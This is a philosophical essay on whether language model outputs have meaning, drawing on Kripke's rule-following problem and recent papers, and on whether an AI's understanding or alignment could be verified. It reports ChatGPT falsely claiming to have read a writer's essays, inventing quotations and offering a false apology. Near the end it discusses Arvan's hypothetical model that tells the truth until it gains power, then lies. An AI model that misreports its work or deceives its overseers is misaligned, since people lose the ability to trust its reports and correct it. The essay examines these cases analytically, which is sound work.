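Designers may be able to give a system's words a meaning even when nobody intended any particular sentence. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues this for proper names. On Kripke's theory of names, a man can refer to Einstein even if his only belief about him is the false one that Einstein invented the atomic bomb, because a chain of speakers links his use of the name to Einstein himself. The philosopher Steffen Koch argues that chatbots join such chains through the texts they train on. The essay disagrees, arguing that training uses the texts only as data about which words tend to follow which, much as someone counting how often "and" occurs in Kant ignores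 what Kant meant.

The essay proposes that ChatGPT's answers are true or false because its designers built it to answer questions with true sentences, and succeeded. A thermostat has no intentions, but its reading of 70.3 degrees is true or false because somebody designed it to show the temperature. If a father and son both called Samuel share an e-mail account and the bank's computer writes to "Samuel", the name refers to only one of them, even though no human had either in mind. The essay also imagines a duplicate of ChatGPT that arose by accident and never trained on anything people wrote. It would print the same sentences, but none of them would be true.

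The bank example is a clearer case of derived meaning than the ChatGPT case it is meant to support. The father meant himself by "Samuel" when he filled in a form, and the bank computer's use of the name derives from that intention. ChatGPT's designers had no particular Tom Jones in mind. They wanted its answers to be true in general, but this aim can't by itself settle whom the name refers to, because whether "Tom Jones performed in Las Vegas" is true depends on who Tom Jones is. The essay fills the gap by treating a chatbot's names as something like detailed descriptions, such as the singer of a certain song or the lyricist of a certain musical. Kripke used cases like the Einstein one to argue against this theory of human names, and the essay accepts that chatbots and people refer in different ways.

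If the proposal works, it gives chatbots derived meaning but leaves open whether they have intentions of their own. Derived meaning is easy to create. The company can make "total" in the reports mean the sum of the lines just by using it that way. Because the company's use is enough to give the word that meaning, the meaning doesn't show whether the system understood the instruction.

### Ross and the claim that no machine adds

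Kripke and Boghossian allow that a machine adds relative to its designer, but Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, denies that any machine adds at all. He calls a process determinate if it realises one function and excludes every function incompatible with it. He argues that some thinking is determinate but no physical process is, so determinate thinking can't be wholly physical.

Ross says that someone who adds 11 and 11 is doing something that would have given 44 if the numbers had been 22 and 22. The whole function is present in the single case, so adding can't consist in a list of answers. A device that fetched each answer in a sealed envelope could give all the same answers without adding. Ross also says that looking inside a machine can't show that it adds, because some quus-like function will always fit the machine equally well, such as one that agrees with addition until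 after the universe has probably ended.

Kripke's sceptic says there is no fact about which function the machine computes. Ross replies that it computes none of the candidate functions, because to compute addition it would have to rule out quus, and it doesn't. On his view, the machine "adds the way puppets walk", simulating addition reliably enough to be useful without actually adding.

Ross thinks we would have to give up far too much to say the same of people. If nobody ever adds or reasons validly, there is no mathematics or logic, and no valid argument for the claim that nobody does. And to deny that we add, we have to think of addition and not of quus, which already requires a determinate thought. Feser (2013), in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, develops these replies and connects them with the primitive answer to Kripke. A written word has a shape as well as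 a meaning, so we can always imagine the same shape with another meaning. Feser takes from scholastic philosophy the idea that a concept is a sign with no nature apart from what it signifies. If so, the sceptic has nothing to reinterpret. Feser grants that this may leave meaning mysterious, but he prefers that to an incoherent view.

In *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism*, Dillard (2011) argues against Ross that some physical devices do have determinate functions. As Feser reports the objection, an AND gate, which switches on only when both inputs are on, really is different from an OR gate, which needs only one. Feser answers that whether a circuit is a working AND gate or a faulty gate of another kind depends on what its designer intended. Dillard is right that the gates differ physically, and the difference matters in practice. An engineer inspecting a calculator's circuits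 could discover a separate branch that returns 5 for large numbers, but she would still need to know what the calculator was for before she could call the branch a fault.

The weaker point in Ross's argument is the inference that a machine computes no function because the physical facts don't determine which one it computes. This follows only if nothing besides the physical facts could determine it. Ross concludes that something else does in people, but for machines he simply says we have no doubt that the processes in a computer are entirely physical. Ramos-Díaz reaches a similar conclusion about Stabler's wire but is more careful here. He concludes that physical things don't follow rules in virtue of their physical properties *alone*, and he leaves open that one might do so through some further, nonphysical capacity.

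### Brains are physical too

A designer's brain, like a machine, is a finite physical object that breaks down. If a machine's physics leaves its function open, so that a designer has to settle it, then the designer's brain seems to need someone to settle its function too, and so on without end. The philosopher Daniel Dennett accepts that nothing has original meaning. Ramos-Díaz calls this incoherent and says the regress has to stop at the human mind, which therefore can't be purely physical. Making God the brain's programmer wouldn't help because, as Feser points out, the meaning of our thoughts would then lie in God's mind and not in ours, just as the meaning of a sentence lies in the minds of the people who use it.

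A primitivist can also stop the regress at people. On this view, Jones means addition because of a primitive fact about him, which settles what his finite brain leaves open. But then it is hard to see why a finite computer couldn't have a primitive fact of its own. The reason can't be that computers are finite and break down, because the same is true of Jones. Being made of matter isn't a sufficient reason either. Even Feser, who thinks thought has an immaterial aspect, holds that human thought normally also needs a brain. He compares thoughts to sentences, which need ink or sound although their meaning isn't reducible to either.

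Feser treats computers differently because they are artefacts, whose functions people impose from outside, whereas a living thing has purposes that belong to its own nature. This argument has force for someone who accepts his Aristotelian account of nature, but primitivism about meaning doesn't require that account. A thing can also have purposes of its own in addition to those imposed from outside. Breeders produced sheepdogs to herd sheep, but sheepdogs also want to eat. Since sheepdogs are alive, the example doesn't show that a computer could have purposes of its own, only that being made for a purpose isn't enough to prove it couldn't.

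Whether anything else could prevent a computer from meaning addition depends on the kind of primitivism. If meaning supervenes on the other facts, a computer can mean addition only if the other facts about it settle that it does, and primitivists have no general account of which facts are enough. If laws connect physical states with meanings, those laws might cover computer chips or only living brains. On the free-floating version, nothing else prevents a computer from having a primitive meaning fact, but there is also no reason to expect any particular computer to have one.

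We do have better reason to believe in a primitive meaning fact about people than about machines. If Ross and Feser are right, we can't coherently deny that we mean addition ourselves. But we can coherently deny that the invoice system means anything, because its code and parameters explain the figures it reports, and the company's use of the reports explains what the figures mean to the company. So the argument for primitive facts about people doesn't carry over to machines, although this doesn't rule out such facts about machines.

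## Whether a language model could have meaning facts of its own

Primitivists say what meaning facts are not, but this doesn't settle which things can have them. The question is especially hard for language models. A language model is a neural network that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict how a text continues, and a chatbot uses one to write its answers by making such predictions repeatedly. If the invoice system is a language model, it can both report a total and explain in good English what a total is, so it can seem to mean what we mean by the word.

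### Who can mean something?

A primitivist could reserve meaning for conscious subjects or for those who take part in a practice of correcting one another, or could attribute it to any system with the right organisation.

Philosophers such as Terence Horgan, George Graham and Angela Mendelovici defend theories of *phenomenal intentionality*, which hold that the content of our thoughts ultimately comes from conscious experience. You can read the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window" as being about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and you can notice yourself switching from one reading to the other. If the difference between the readings is part of your experience, then experience may settle what a thought is about where behaviour and brain states leave several possibilities open.

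Primitivists can accept this only if they take the experience to have its content already. If we could describe the experience completely without mentioning meaning, the theory would reduce meaning to something else. Kripke's objection that meaning addition has no distinctive feel also applies, and it is hard to see how meaning addition could feel different from meaning a function that differs from it only for numbers too long to read. A defender can answer that understanding "plus" is itself an experience of meaning addition, but then the experience is as primitive as the meaning was. On this view, a language model that isn't conscious means nothing by "total", however well it adds, while a conscious one might. There is no agreed test for consciousness in machines, so it would still be hard to settle whether a model means anything.

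Others look to social practice. Verheggen requires a speaker to have talked with someone else, and Child's chimpanzees follow a rule only against a background of teaching and correction. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio 2026) applies a similar idea to language models. On this account, a speaker who makes a claim takes on a commitment. Other people can challenge the claim and ask for reasons, and she loses credit if she has none. She also holds others to what they say. People assess a model's outputs in this way, but the model doesn't assess anyone and has nothing to lose when a claim turns out to be false.

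Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, describe an exchange that could serve as an illustration. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It produced an assurance that it had read every word and quotations of lines she hadn't written. When she objected, it produced an apology and an explanation that was also false. Although the apology was worded as a correction, only Guinzburg was checking anything against the facts.

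Fenoglio concludes that today's models have no standing as speakers. Better performance wouldn't change this, because standing depends on a system's position in a practice, not on what it can do. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position. But this account can make standing look too easy to acquire. Suppose the company lets the invoice system dispute its accountants' figures, and stops relying on it for a month whenever it gets one wrong. The system would then seem to have a place in the practice, although nothing inside it has changed. Fenoglio could reply that the system doesn't bear the consequences of its mistakes. But if that is because it doesn't care about them, the requirement concerns the system's own nature after all. A primitivist can still treat participation as a necessary condition, as Verheggen does, without claiming that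 participation explains meaning in terms that leave meaning out.

The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière find a more modest kind of correction in training. Developers usually finish a chatbot by having people rate its answers. The raters hold the answers to a standard of truth, which on this view can give the chatbot's words a reference. Søgaard (2025) objects in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* that a model might already be so good that the ratings change nothing in it. The model would then be identical before and after the ratings, yet its words would refer only after them. Søgaard finds this absurd, especially since engineers routinely copy models. It is odd, but someone who thinks that meaning depends on history, as being a real dollar does, can accept it.

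On the most permissive view, lawful primitivists could hold that the laws connecting physical states with meanings apply to a system's organisation, the way its parts work together, whatever those parts are made of. David Chalmers has defended a similar principle for consciousness by imagining that chips gradually replace someone's neurons, and the idea carries over to meaning. If each chip did exactly what the old neuron had done, Jones would go on adding, correcting his mistakes and explaining what "plus" means. It is hard to believe that he would stop meaning addition at any particular chip. This gives some reason to think that silicon is no obstacle. But Jones would still have the organisation of a human brain, which a language model lacks, so the thought experiment doesn't show that a language model is organised in the right way. Boghossian's finitude argument also implies that organisation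 can't explain meaning, so the law connecting the two would have no further explanation.

### An argument that the outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, offer an argument about current language models that doesn't require a choice between these views. It has two premises:

1. Words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions and other attitudes.
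2. Language models don't have such intentions or attitudes.

It follows that the outputs of language models are meaningless. The argument does not assume primitivism, so it could appeal to people who reject primitivism.

The main support for the first premise is a case about the word "bat". Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat, so they naturally take her to be talking about sports equipment, which would make her sentence true. Yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false, and they infer that her intention to talk about the animal helps to determine what "bat" means here. The relevant intention can also be another speaker's. If Sita overhears that a bat is stuck in the window and repeats this without knowing which kind, her report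 has whatever meaning the first speaker gave it.

Ambiguity is only the most obvious case. If Malik is five years old and measures 130 centimetres, the truth of "Malik is quite tall" depends on whether the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds or with people in general. They argue that even a word with a single dictionary meaning is only a sound or a mark until a speaker connects it with the conventions of a particular language. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but may be about a car in Britain.

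Small children can speak without thinking about conventions, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't require conscious planning. Sita can have an implicit belief about what "bat" means if she has separate internal representations for the animal and the equipment, each corresponding to its own sense of the word. She has an implicit intention to talk about the animal if the animal representation leads her to speak. Kripke's sceptic would ask what makes a representation one of addition rather than quus. Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't try to answer the sceptic, because they assume that people's concepts have contents.

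Stone and Stojnić reject the first premise, using examples of human error. Someone who intends to say that cats belong to the family Felidae may slip and say "rats" instead. What she says is false, and she would lose the point in a quiz, though she never intended to use the word "rats". In another example, a doctor wants to remind a child about a test at four o'clock but sends the message to a nurse by mistake, and the nurse tests a patient. The nurse can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions. On Stone and Stojnić's account, the process that selects an item from the speaker's mental vocabulary and the history that connects that item with earlier uses together determine which word the speaker used, and this may not match the speaker's intention.

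Their account can also handle Sita's bat without mentioning what she intended to communicate. She selected the item for the animal, so her sentence is about an animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that all these slips come from people who have many intentions, one of which went wrong. The examples don't show that something with no intentions could produce meaningful words.

The two sides also disagree about pronouns. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that only the speaker's intentions could settle who is wearing whose glasses in "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Stone and Stojnić reply with "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Hearers find this odd because they take "her" to refer to Reagan, and it still sounds wrong when the speaker makes clear that she intended Thatcher. So a rule of the language can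 override a speaker's intention. But the sentence about the glasses has several acceptable readings, and it is less clear what, apart from the speaker, could determine which one is meant.

Stone and Stojnić argue only that the sentences have meaning. They set aside whether a chatbot itself means anything by them, so even if they are right about the first premise, the model may have no meaning fact of its own. The second premise matters more for that question, because if a language model has no attitudes of the right kind, it doesn't mean anything by its words, even if the words have a meaning.

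### What happens to "bat" inside a transformer

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the second premise with facts about how language models work. A program first splits the text into tokens, which are strings of characters that often occur together and may not match units of meaning. The model has one *vector*, a long list of numbers, for each token. The vector for "bat" is the same whichever kind of bat the writer had in mind. They conclude that a state involving this vector can't determine which kind the model's output is about.

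They are right about the first step but not about the later ones. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains the difference. In older systems a word kept one vector throughout, so "bank" had the same vector in texts about rivers and in texts about money. Current language models use a design called the *transformer*, which changes each vector in the light of the surrounding text. Call the vectors for a stretch of text x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. To update the vector in position i, the model first computes a score for each position j that it can draw on:

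score(i, j) = Q(xᵢ) · K(xⱼ)

The dot means that the model multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It then turns the scores into positive weights w(i, j) that add up to 1, and forms a new vector:

yᵢ = w(i, 1)V(x₁) + w(i, 2)V(x₂) + w(i, 3)V(x₃) + …

Training adjusts the transformations Q, K and V so the model can learn which other words matter to a given word and what to take from them. The model repeats this calculation through many layers, running several in parallel in each. In a chatbot, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

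Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine someone asking a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and being told that a bat is a mammal that can fly. They hold that there is no fact about what "bat" means in this answer. But when the model processes "bat", the earlier question about flying mammals affects the vector in that position, and a question about baseball would have affected it differently. Stone and Stojnić describe how training produces such differences for the word "racket". To predict nearby words, the model has to push the vectors for some occurrences towards "tennis" and "serve", and those for others towards "din" and "banging". They cite strong evidence that language models generally encode fine distinctions between the senses of a word.

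The model's later states can therefore distinguish the two kinds of bat, though its input vectors can't. In some cases there may still be less to settle which kind the model means than there is for Sita. If it begins a story with the words "A bat", nothing earlier favours either kind, and the probability it gave to the word may combine continuations about animals with continuations about baseball. Perhaps there is then no fact about which kind it meant. But that would affect only a few outputs, so it wouldn't be a reason to call all of them meaningless.

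Even if the model's states for "bat" fall into two groups, something more has to make one of the groups about animals. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that any set of vectors has infinitely many possible interpretations. Kripke's sceptic would say the same of any set of brain states. If Sita can still have a concept of the animal, then the fact that other interpretations are possible can't alone show that the model lacks that concept.

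Their other reasons concern training and randomness. They argue that because developers train a model to predict tokens, any beliefs it has are about which tokens go together, and any intention it has is to predict the next one. When Sita is asked the way from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers which train goes there, whereas the model, on their view, has only learned about tokens. Søgaard answers that models are too small to memorise more than a fraction of their training text, so they have to find some other way to predict it, which can include learning how the things in the text are related. This is a good reason not to infer a model's beliefs from its training task, but it doesn't show that the model has any. As for randomness, a chatbot usually picks each token at random, favouring the more probable ones, so it can give inconsistent answers to the same question. An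 invoice system that reported the total of the same invoice as $12,400 on Monday and $5 on Tuesday would not seem to have a settled understanding of "total". But engineers can turn this randomness off, so it is not an essential feature of language models.

### AND-gates and English*

Some philosophers think a model could learn at least the logical words from text alone. On their view, you mean *and* by "and" if you are disposed to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and to infer either one from "A and B". Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that very different things can fit this pattern. Their example is an AND-gate, whose two states may stand for on and off, bright and dim, or any other pair. (The gate computes "and" if we read high voltage as true and low voltage as false, but "or" if we read them the other way round.) A model that follows the pattern therefore means *and* only if the sentences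 on either side of the word already express something true or false.

This is a good reply to the view that the pattern is enough, but it isn't a separate reason to think that models mean nothing, because it relies on the earlier argument that a model's sentences express nothing. Neurons can also follow the pattern, so a primitivist will say that the pattern alone doesn't make a person mean *and* either.

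Hattiangadi and Schoubye direct another thought experiment at Lederman and Mahowald's *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024). Lederman and Mahowald begin by defending the idea that a model's sentences can have derived meaning, which comes from the people who wrote the training text. If a loose page about Shakespeare flies into a faulty photocopier, the copy is still about Shakespeare. But if a program that picks single words at random from a collection of texts happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", each word would keep its reference, but the string would be a fluke and not really a sentence. Lederman and Mahowald think that language models do better than this program because the models are sensitive to whether their training text is intelligible, and would produce gibberish if they had learned from gibberish.

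A hypothetical community speaks English*, a language with the same syntax as English but very different meanings, and has written exactly the same texts as we have. A model trained on their texts would plausibly end up with the same parameters as a model trained on ours, and would produce the same outputs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that language models are sensitive to statistical patterns that accompany intelligibility, not to intelligibility itself.

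The English* example does little to weaken Lederman and Mahowald's argument. Texts in English* are as intelligible to their readers as ours are to us, so the example changes what the texts mean but not how intelligible they are. A photocopier would also print the same marks from a page of English* as from the matching page of English, yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies normally keep the meaning of their originals. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that a model writes new sentences while a copier repeats old ones, which may be a good objection but doesn't depend on the English* example.

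English* shows that a model's weights alone don't determine what it means, because the weights would be the same whatever the words meant. Many primitivists already believe the same about brains. English* doesn't show that a model can't mean anything at all, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't use it to argue that. Such an argument would also rule out meaning in people. Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid that people call "water" looks and tastes like ours but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone on either planet knew any chemistry, speakers on both thought about their liquids in the same way, but their words referred to different things. Nobody concludes that neither group meant anything. Lawful primitivists will add that a duplicate of Jones's brain might mean quus in a world with other laws. If that possibility were enough to rule out meaning, Jones wouldn't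 mean anything either.

It also highlights a real difference between text-only models and most people. A child who grew up among speakers of English* would hear "cat" in the presence of different things, so her brain would develop differently, while a model that learned only from text would be unaffected. This matters if meaning requires sensitivity to the world beyond the text. But a model that also learned from labelled photographs would be affected too, and a person could be as isolated as the text-only model. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and whose only contact with the outside is a screen that displays text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it well and sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" If the people at the other end had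 been writing English*, Izzy's brain might have developed in just the same way, yet most of us would think that he means something. Someone who ties meaning to consciousness can say that he does because he is conscious, but then his consciousness distinguishes him from the model, and not his contact with the world.

### Which replies can a primitivist accept?

Mandelkern and Linzen use Izzy to support *externalism*, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Their main example resembles Kripke's man who is wrong about Einstein. Luke, a student, has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, and it is false, but when he repeats it he still refers to Peano. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in sand wouldn't be referring to anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen think the difference is that Luke belongs to a community whose use of the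 name goes back to Peano. If a language model belongs to that community too, its word "Peano" refers to Peano. They point out that chatbots converse in ordinary ways and so look much more like Luke than like the ants, though they don't claim to have proved that a language model belongs to the community.

Kripke thought that borrowing a name requires intending to use it for the same thing as the person you heard it from. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and decide to give it to your pet aardvark, you aren't using it for the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye rely on this point, and Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, note that Putnam required something similar of members of a linguistic community. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention can't be very sophisticated, since children refer to things without a clear idea of a speech community.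 They leave open whether a model could have such an intention.

Koch argues in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* that a name used by a language model can refer even if the model has no intention to use it as earlier speakers did. That intention serves to keep new uses of a name in line with earlier ones, and training does this for a model by making it use words as its training texts do. Koch also argues that a borrowed name keeps its reference unless the borrower forms an intention to use it differently. Koch assumes that language models have no mental states, and claims only that their *words* refer.

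Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever proposed a different condition in a 2021 book. As Hattiangadi and Schoubye report it, a system can refer to an object if that object was the main causal source of a body of information the system received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model has only vectors, not information about objects, and that not every effect represents its cause. They also worry that if a famous boxer were the main source of the name "Muhammad", the model would refer to him even when telling another Muhammad his credit score. This worry depends on the model having just one vector for the name, but the model's later states can vary with the conversation.

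A primitivist can accept much of this as an account of how words keep a reference that people have given them. Luke and the model may both owe their use of "Peano" to people who knew the man. But the causal proposal can't explain how "plus" refers to addition, because addition doesn't cause anything. People's uses of "plus" did shape the training texts, but those uses are finite and also fit quus-like functions. If the model's "plus" stands for addition, it does so because the people who wrote the texts meant addition by it, so its meaning is derived. A primitivist has to reject any causal theory that claims to explain how a system could mean addition in its own right.

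Lederman and Mahowald themselves doubt that all the meaning in a language model's output is derived. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up a new name for that person and state true facts about them. It described a "Marion Starlight" who wrote against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The description is plainly of Robespierre, but probably nobody had called him Marion Starlight before, so the name can't have got its reference from earlier uses. Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the reference could come from the people who rated the model's answers, built it, wrote the prompt or read the reply, but they doubt each suggestion. For instance, the name would seem to refer to Robespierre even if a random process had produced the prompt.

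A simpler explanation is that the model intended the name "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. According to *interpretationism*, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if we can explain its behaviour well by supposing that it is rational and has them. Lederman and Mahowald argue that anyone who gives this theory some credence should take the case as some evidence that language models have intentions. Stone and Stojnić reply that a friend playing the same game might have another revolutionary, Paul Barras, in mind and misremember the facts. Her description would still fit Robespierre, and they think the name would refer to him whatever she intended. This weakens the argument from reference, but the supposed intention would also explain how the model answers further questions about Marion Starlight.

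Primitivists can't accept interpretationism as an account of what meaning is, because it makes meaning depend on how best to explain behaviour. But they can agree that behaviour like this is a sign of intention, if they have some reason to think the two occur together. Stone and Stojnić report that Cappelen and Dever reach a much bolder conclusion in more recent work, where they treat ChatGPT as a full linguistic agent with beliefs and desires. Primitivists could accept this conclusion too. Stone and Stojnić object that Cappelen and Dever don't explain what ChatGPT's communicative intentions could be, given how the system works. Primitivists don't think intentions need such an explanation, but they still need a reason to believe that ChatGPT has any.

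### Alien contents

So far, the alternatives to meaning the total have all been functions we can write down. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) argue that an AI system could have contents that no human language expresses. They imagine that people in some community are dying younger and nobody knows why, so researchers give a system medical records, weather data, traffic records and much else. The system identifies a crucial factor and gives as examples some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor may be an unknown disease, which we could name. But it may also cut across all our categories, so that we wouldn't know what sort of thing to look for. A system that designs its own maps could even stop using anything we would recognise as a map.

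A system with alien contents might still write perfect English. Cappelen and Dever point out that if a system outputs "Lucie is high risk", it doesn't follow without further argument that the output means that Lucie is high risk. Similarly, the invoice system's "total" could have its ordinary derived meaning for the company but, for the system, have a content that is neither the sum of the lines nor any quus-like function we could state.

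Cappelen and Dever suggest two ways of dealing with such a system. We could look for a content of our own that plays a similar role, much as "I am in pain" can stand in for "ouch", although the first reports a pain and the second expresses it. Or we could adopt the system's category by defining a new word according to how the system sorts things. Adopting the category won't remove the doubt about the invoice system, because that system has sorted only finitely many cases, and they fit more than one category.

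Primitivists who tie meaning to consciousness or organisation have no reason to expect that human language can express everything a system means. Those who tie meaning to correction will find it harder to accept meanings that human language can't express, because people can't correct a system by standards they don't grasp. The system would need others like itself to correct it.

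## The argument that understanding could never be verified

Suppose that the invoice system does mean something of its own by "total". The company wants to know whether it means the sum of the lines, and primitivism seems to imply that nobody could ever find out:

1. What a system means by the words of its specification is a primitive fact.
2. So no facts about the system's behaviour or internal structure make it the case that it means one thing rather than another.
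3. Anyone who wants to verify what the system means has to rely on its behaviour or internal structure.
4. Facts that don't settle a question can't verify an answer to it.
5. So nobody can verify what the system means by its specification, even in principle.

Suppose the engineers have not only their test results but also every parameter of the system and a complete list of what it would report for every possible invoice, and each figure on the list is the correct sum. According to premise 2, even this doesn't make it the case that the system means the sum, because it could mean a quus-like function and always add by mistake. The engineers have nothing else to go on, so they can't verify what the system means, even with better instruments.

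Kripke's sceptic asked what fact made it true that Jones meant addition, and assumed that Jones knew everything about himself. According to this argument, there is such a fact, but no one observing from outside could know it.

### What the other facts leave open

"Make it the case" in premise 2 can mean either *explain* or *guarantee*. All primitivists deny that behaviour and structure explain what a system means. But premise 4 is about facts that leave a question open, so the argument also needs the claim that behaviour and structure don't guarantee what a system means. Only some primitivists accept that claim.

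Someone who holds only the conceptual claim, that nobody can define meaning in other terms, has no reason to accept premise 2 in either sense. A supervenient primitivist accepts premise 2 when it is about explaining meaning, but thinks that all the non-semantic facts together guarantee what the system means. Engineers who knew all those facts might still be unable to tell which meaning they guarantee, but the obstacle would then be their ignorance of how the facts and the meaning are connected. The relevant facts may also include the system's history and surroundings, which engineers can investigate but premise 3 leaves out.

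According to a lawful primitivist, behaviour and structure guarantee a meaning only in combination with the laws that connect them to meanings. On this view, the argument needs the extra premise that nobody could know those laws. Only the free-floating version provides no guarantee of any kind, so the argument works best for that version, which none of the philosophers discussed so far defends.

### Testimony and recognition

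Jones is a counterexample to premise 3 if we apply it to people. He just knows that "125" fits what he means by "+", without examining his brain or inferring it from the best explanation of his past answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the point about inference in discussing the view that simplicity could rule out quus. A system with meaning facts of its own might know what it means in the same way Jones does.

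The invoice system could perhaps tell us what it means, but we would learn this only if we already understood the words it used. If a new accountant says that by "total" she means the sum of the lines, the company learns what she means from the content of her statement, because it understands her word "sum". The invoice system can print the same sentence. If it means something quus-like by both "sum" and "total", its statement is true and sincere, but the engineers have misunderstood it.

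Wright has proposed that what a person intends depends on her own best judgement about it, and his account extends to meaning. On this view, the system's judgement that it means the sum could help make this true. But a judgement already has content, and Wright takes the notion of judgement as primitive. The engineers would have to know what the system was judging before they could use its judgement to find out what it meant.

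One can also object that a listener hears what a speaker of her own language is saying. She needs the sounds, just as she needs her eyes to see that it is raining, but she doesn't work out their meaning from a description of them. If so, "rely on behaviour" in premise 3 is ambiguous. It could mean that she relies on perceiving behaviour, which is true, or that her evidence consists only of facts that leave meaning out, which is false.

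This is a good objection for conversations between people, but it is less useful for machines, because we hear meaning just as readily when the speaker has none of its own. A passenger who hears a recorded announcement to mind the gap understands it at once, although the loudspeaker doesn't mean anything by it. So the fact that we easily understand the invoice system's reports is not evidence that the system has a meaning fact of its own. Until engineers have some reason to trust its testimony, premise 3 is close to true of their situation.

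### Proof and evidence

Premise 4 is plausible for *strict verification*, which requires evidence that logically excludes every rival account of what the system means, but not for *evidential verification*, which requires evidence that makes one account probable enough for the purpose at hand.

Agarwal (2026) draws a similar contrast between a certificate and evidence in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*. We accept a sorting procedure as correct because we can prove that it puts every admissible list in order, not because it has sorted many lists. If strict verification is the aim, premise 4 is true almost by definition, because evidence that leaves a question open doesn't exclude every rival answer.

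But we know many things without evidence of that kind. Suppose a woman finds fresh hoofprints across her snowy garden in the morning and concludes that a deer came through in the night. The prints aren't what makes her conclusion true, and they don't guarantee it, since a neighbour could have made them with a carved stamp. If a deer did make them and nothing odd was going on, she still knows that one came through. Premise 4 implies that she doesn't, so it is false as a general claim about knowledge. Safety-critical engineering doesn't require proof either. Agarwal notes that regulators approve medical devices and aircraft control systems by measuring how far these systems depart from a defined target and accepting errors below a justified threshold.

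Someone could defend premise 4 for meaning in particular. We know that deer leave hoofprints because people have watched them do it, but nobody has watched a primitive meaning fact produce an invoice total. This difference may be important, but it doesn't follow from the claim that meaning is primitive. A primitive fact is one that nothing else explains, and it could still be regularly connected with things we can observe.

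### The new accountant

Primitivists apply premise 1 to people before they apply it to machines. If we replace the system in the argument with the new accountant, the same reasoning shows that the company can't verify what she means by "total", however many invoices she adds up and however closely anyone studies her brain. Does this refute the argument, or is it a further conclusion we should accept?

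We can accept the argument's conclusion if verification has to be strict. No employer has ever had evidence that logically excluded every quus-like interpretation of an accountant's words, and nobody needs such evidence. The conclusion is much harder to accept if evidential verification is enough, because an employer plainly can know that its accountant means the sum. We are more confident of this than of any general principle about what evidence can verify, so it is more reasonable to reject one of the premises.

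The refutation leaves open which premise to reject. If the argument fails for the accountant because people can recognise meaning in one another's speech, or because our knowledge of her depends on her being human like us, it may still succeed for the invoice system. The comparison shows that a primitive fact about someone else isn't unknowable just because it is primitive, but it doesn't show that the company knows what its system means.

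### Arvan's argument from rival functions

The philosopher Marcus Arvan (2025) argues in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* that nobody can confirm that an AI system is aligned, meaning its behaviour accords with human values. His opinion article in Scientific American draws on a paper he published in the journal *AI & Society*. He compares two functions that a language model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then to lie in pursuit of its goals. All the data from before then fit both functions. That date has passed without a takeover, but the example also works with a later date.

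Arvan thinks the problem is insoluble because a model could face so many situations. Testers can try to provoke bad behaviour, and other researchers can study the network's internals, but both see only a tiny sample of what the model might do. No test, for example, has given a model real power over humanity. However much data researchers gather, infinitely many misaligned functions will fit it, so he concludes that they can never reliably extrapolate from their tests.

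This argument doesn't depend on primitivism. Someone who thinks meaning is only a disposition has the same difficulty, because tests reveal only some of a system's dispositions. Arvan asks which function the model has learned, that is, what it would do in each situation, rather than what it means by its instructions. His own example shows that these questions are different. A model that plans to lie once it is in power has to know what the truth is, so it has understood the instruction and intends to disobey it.

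The two questions are easy to confuse. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies Kripke's argument to language models. It argues that if meaning is just use, we can understand why a model does well on inputs that resemble its training data, but we can't justify assuming that an expression will keep the same meaning on inputs far outside that range. This is Arvan's problem if "the same meaning" requires only the right answers in new cases, but right answers may not be enough if it requires that the model mean the same thing.

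### How probable are the rivals?

In the journal paper, Arvan makes a stronger claim, that misalignment is always vastly more probable than alignment, whatever the evidence. This doesn't follow from the number of rival functions. Let A be the hypothesis that the invoice system has learned to report the sum of the lines. Let Qₙ be the hypothesis that it has learned to report the sum up to n thousand dollars, and $5 for anything above that. If A and Qₙ both predict all the test results, Bayes' theorem gives:

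P(A | tests) / P(Qₙ | tests) = P(A) / P(Qₙ)

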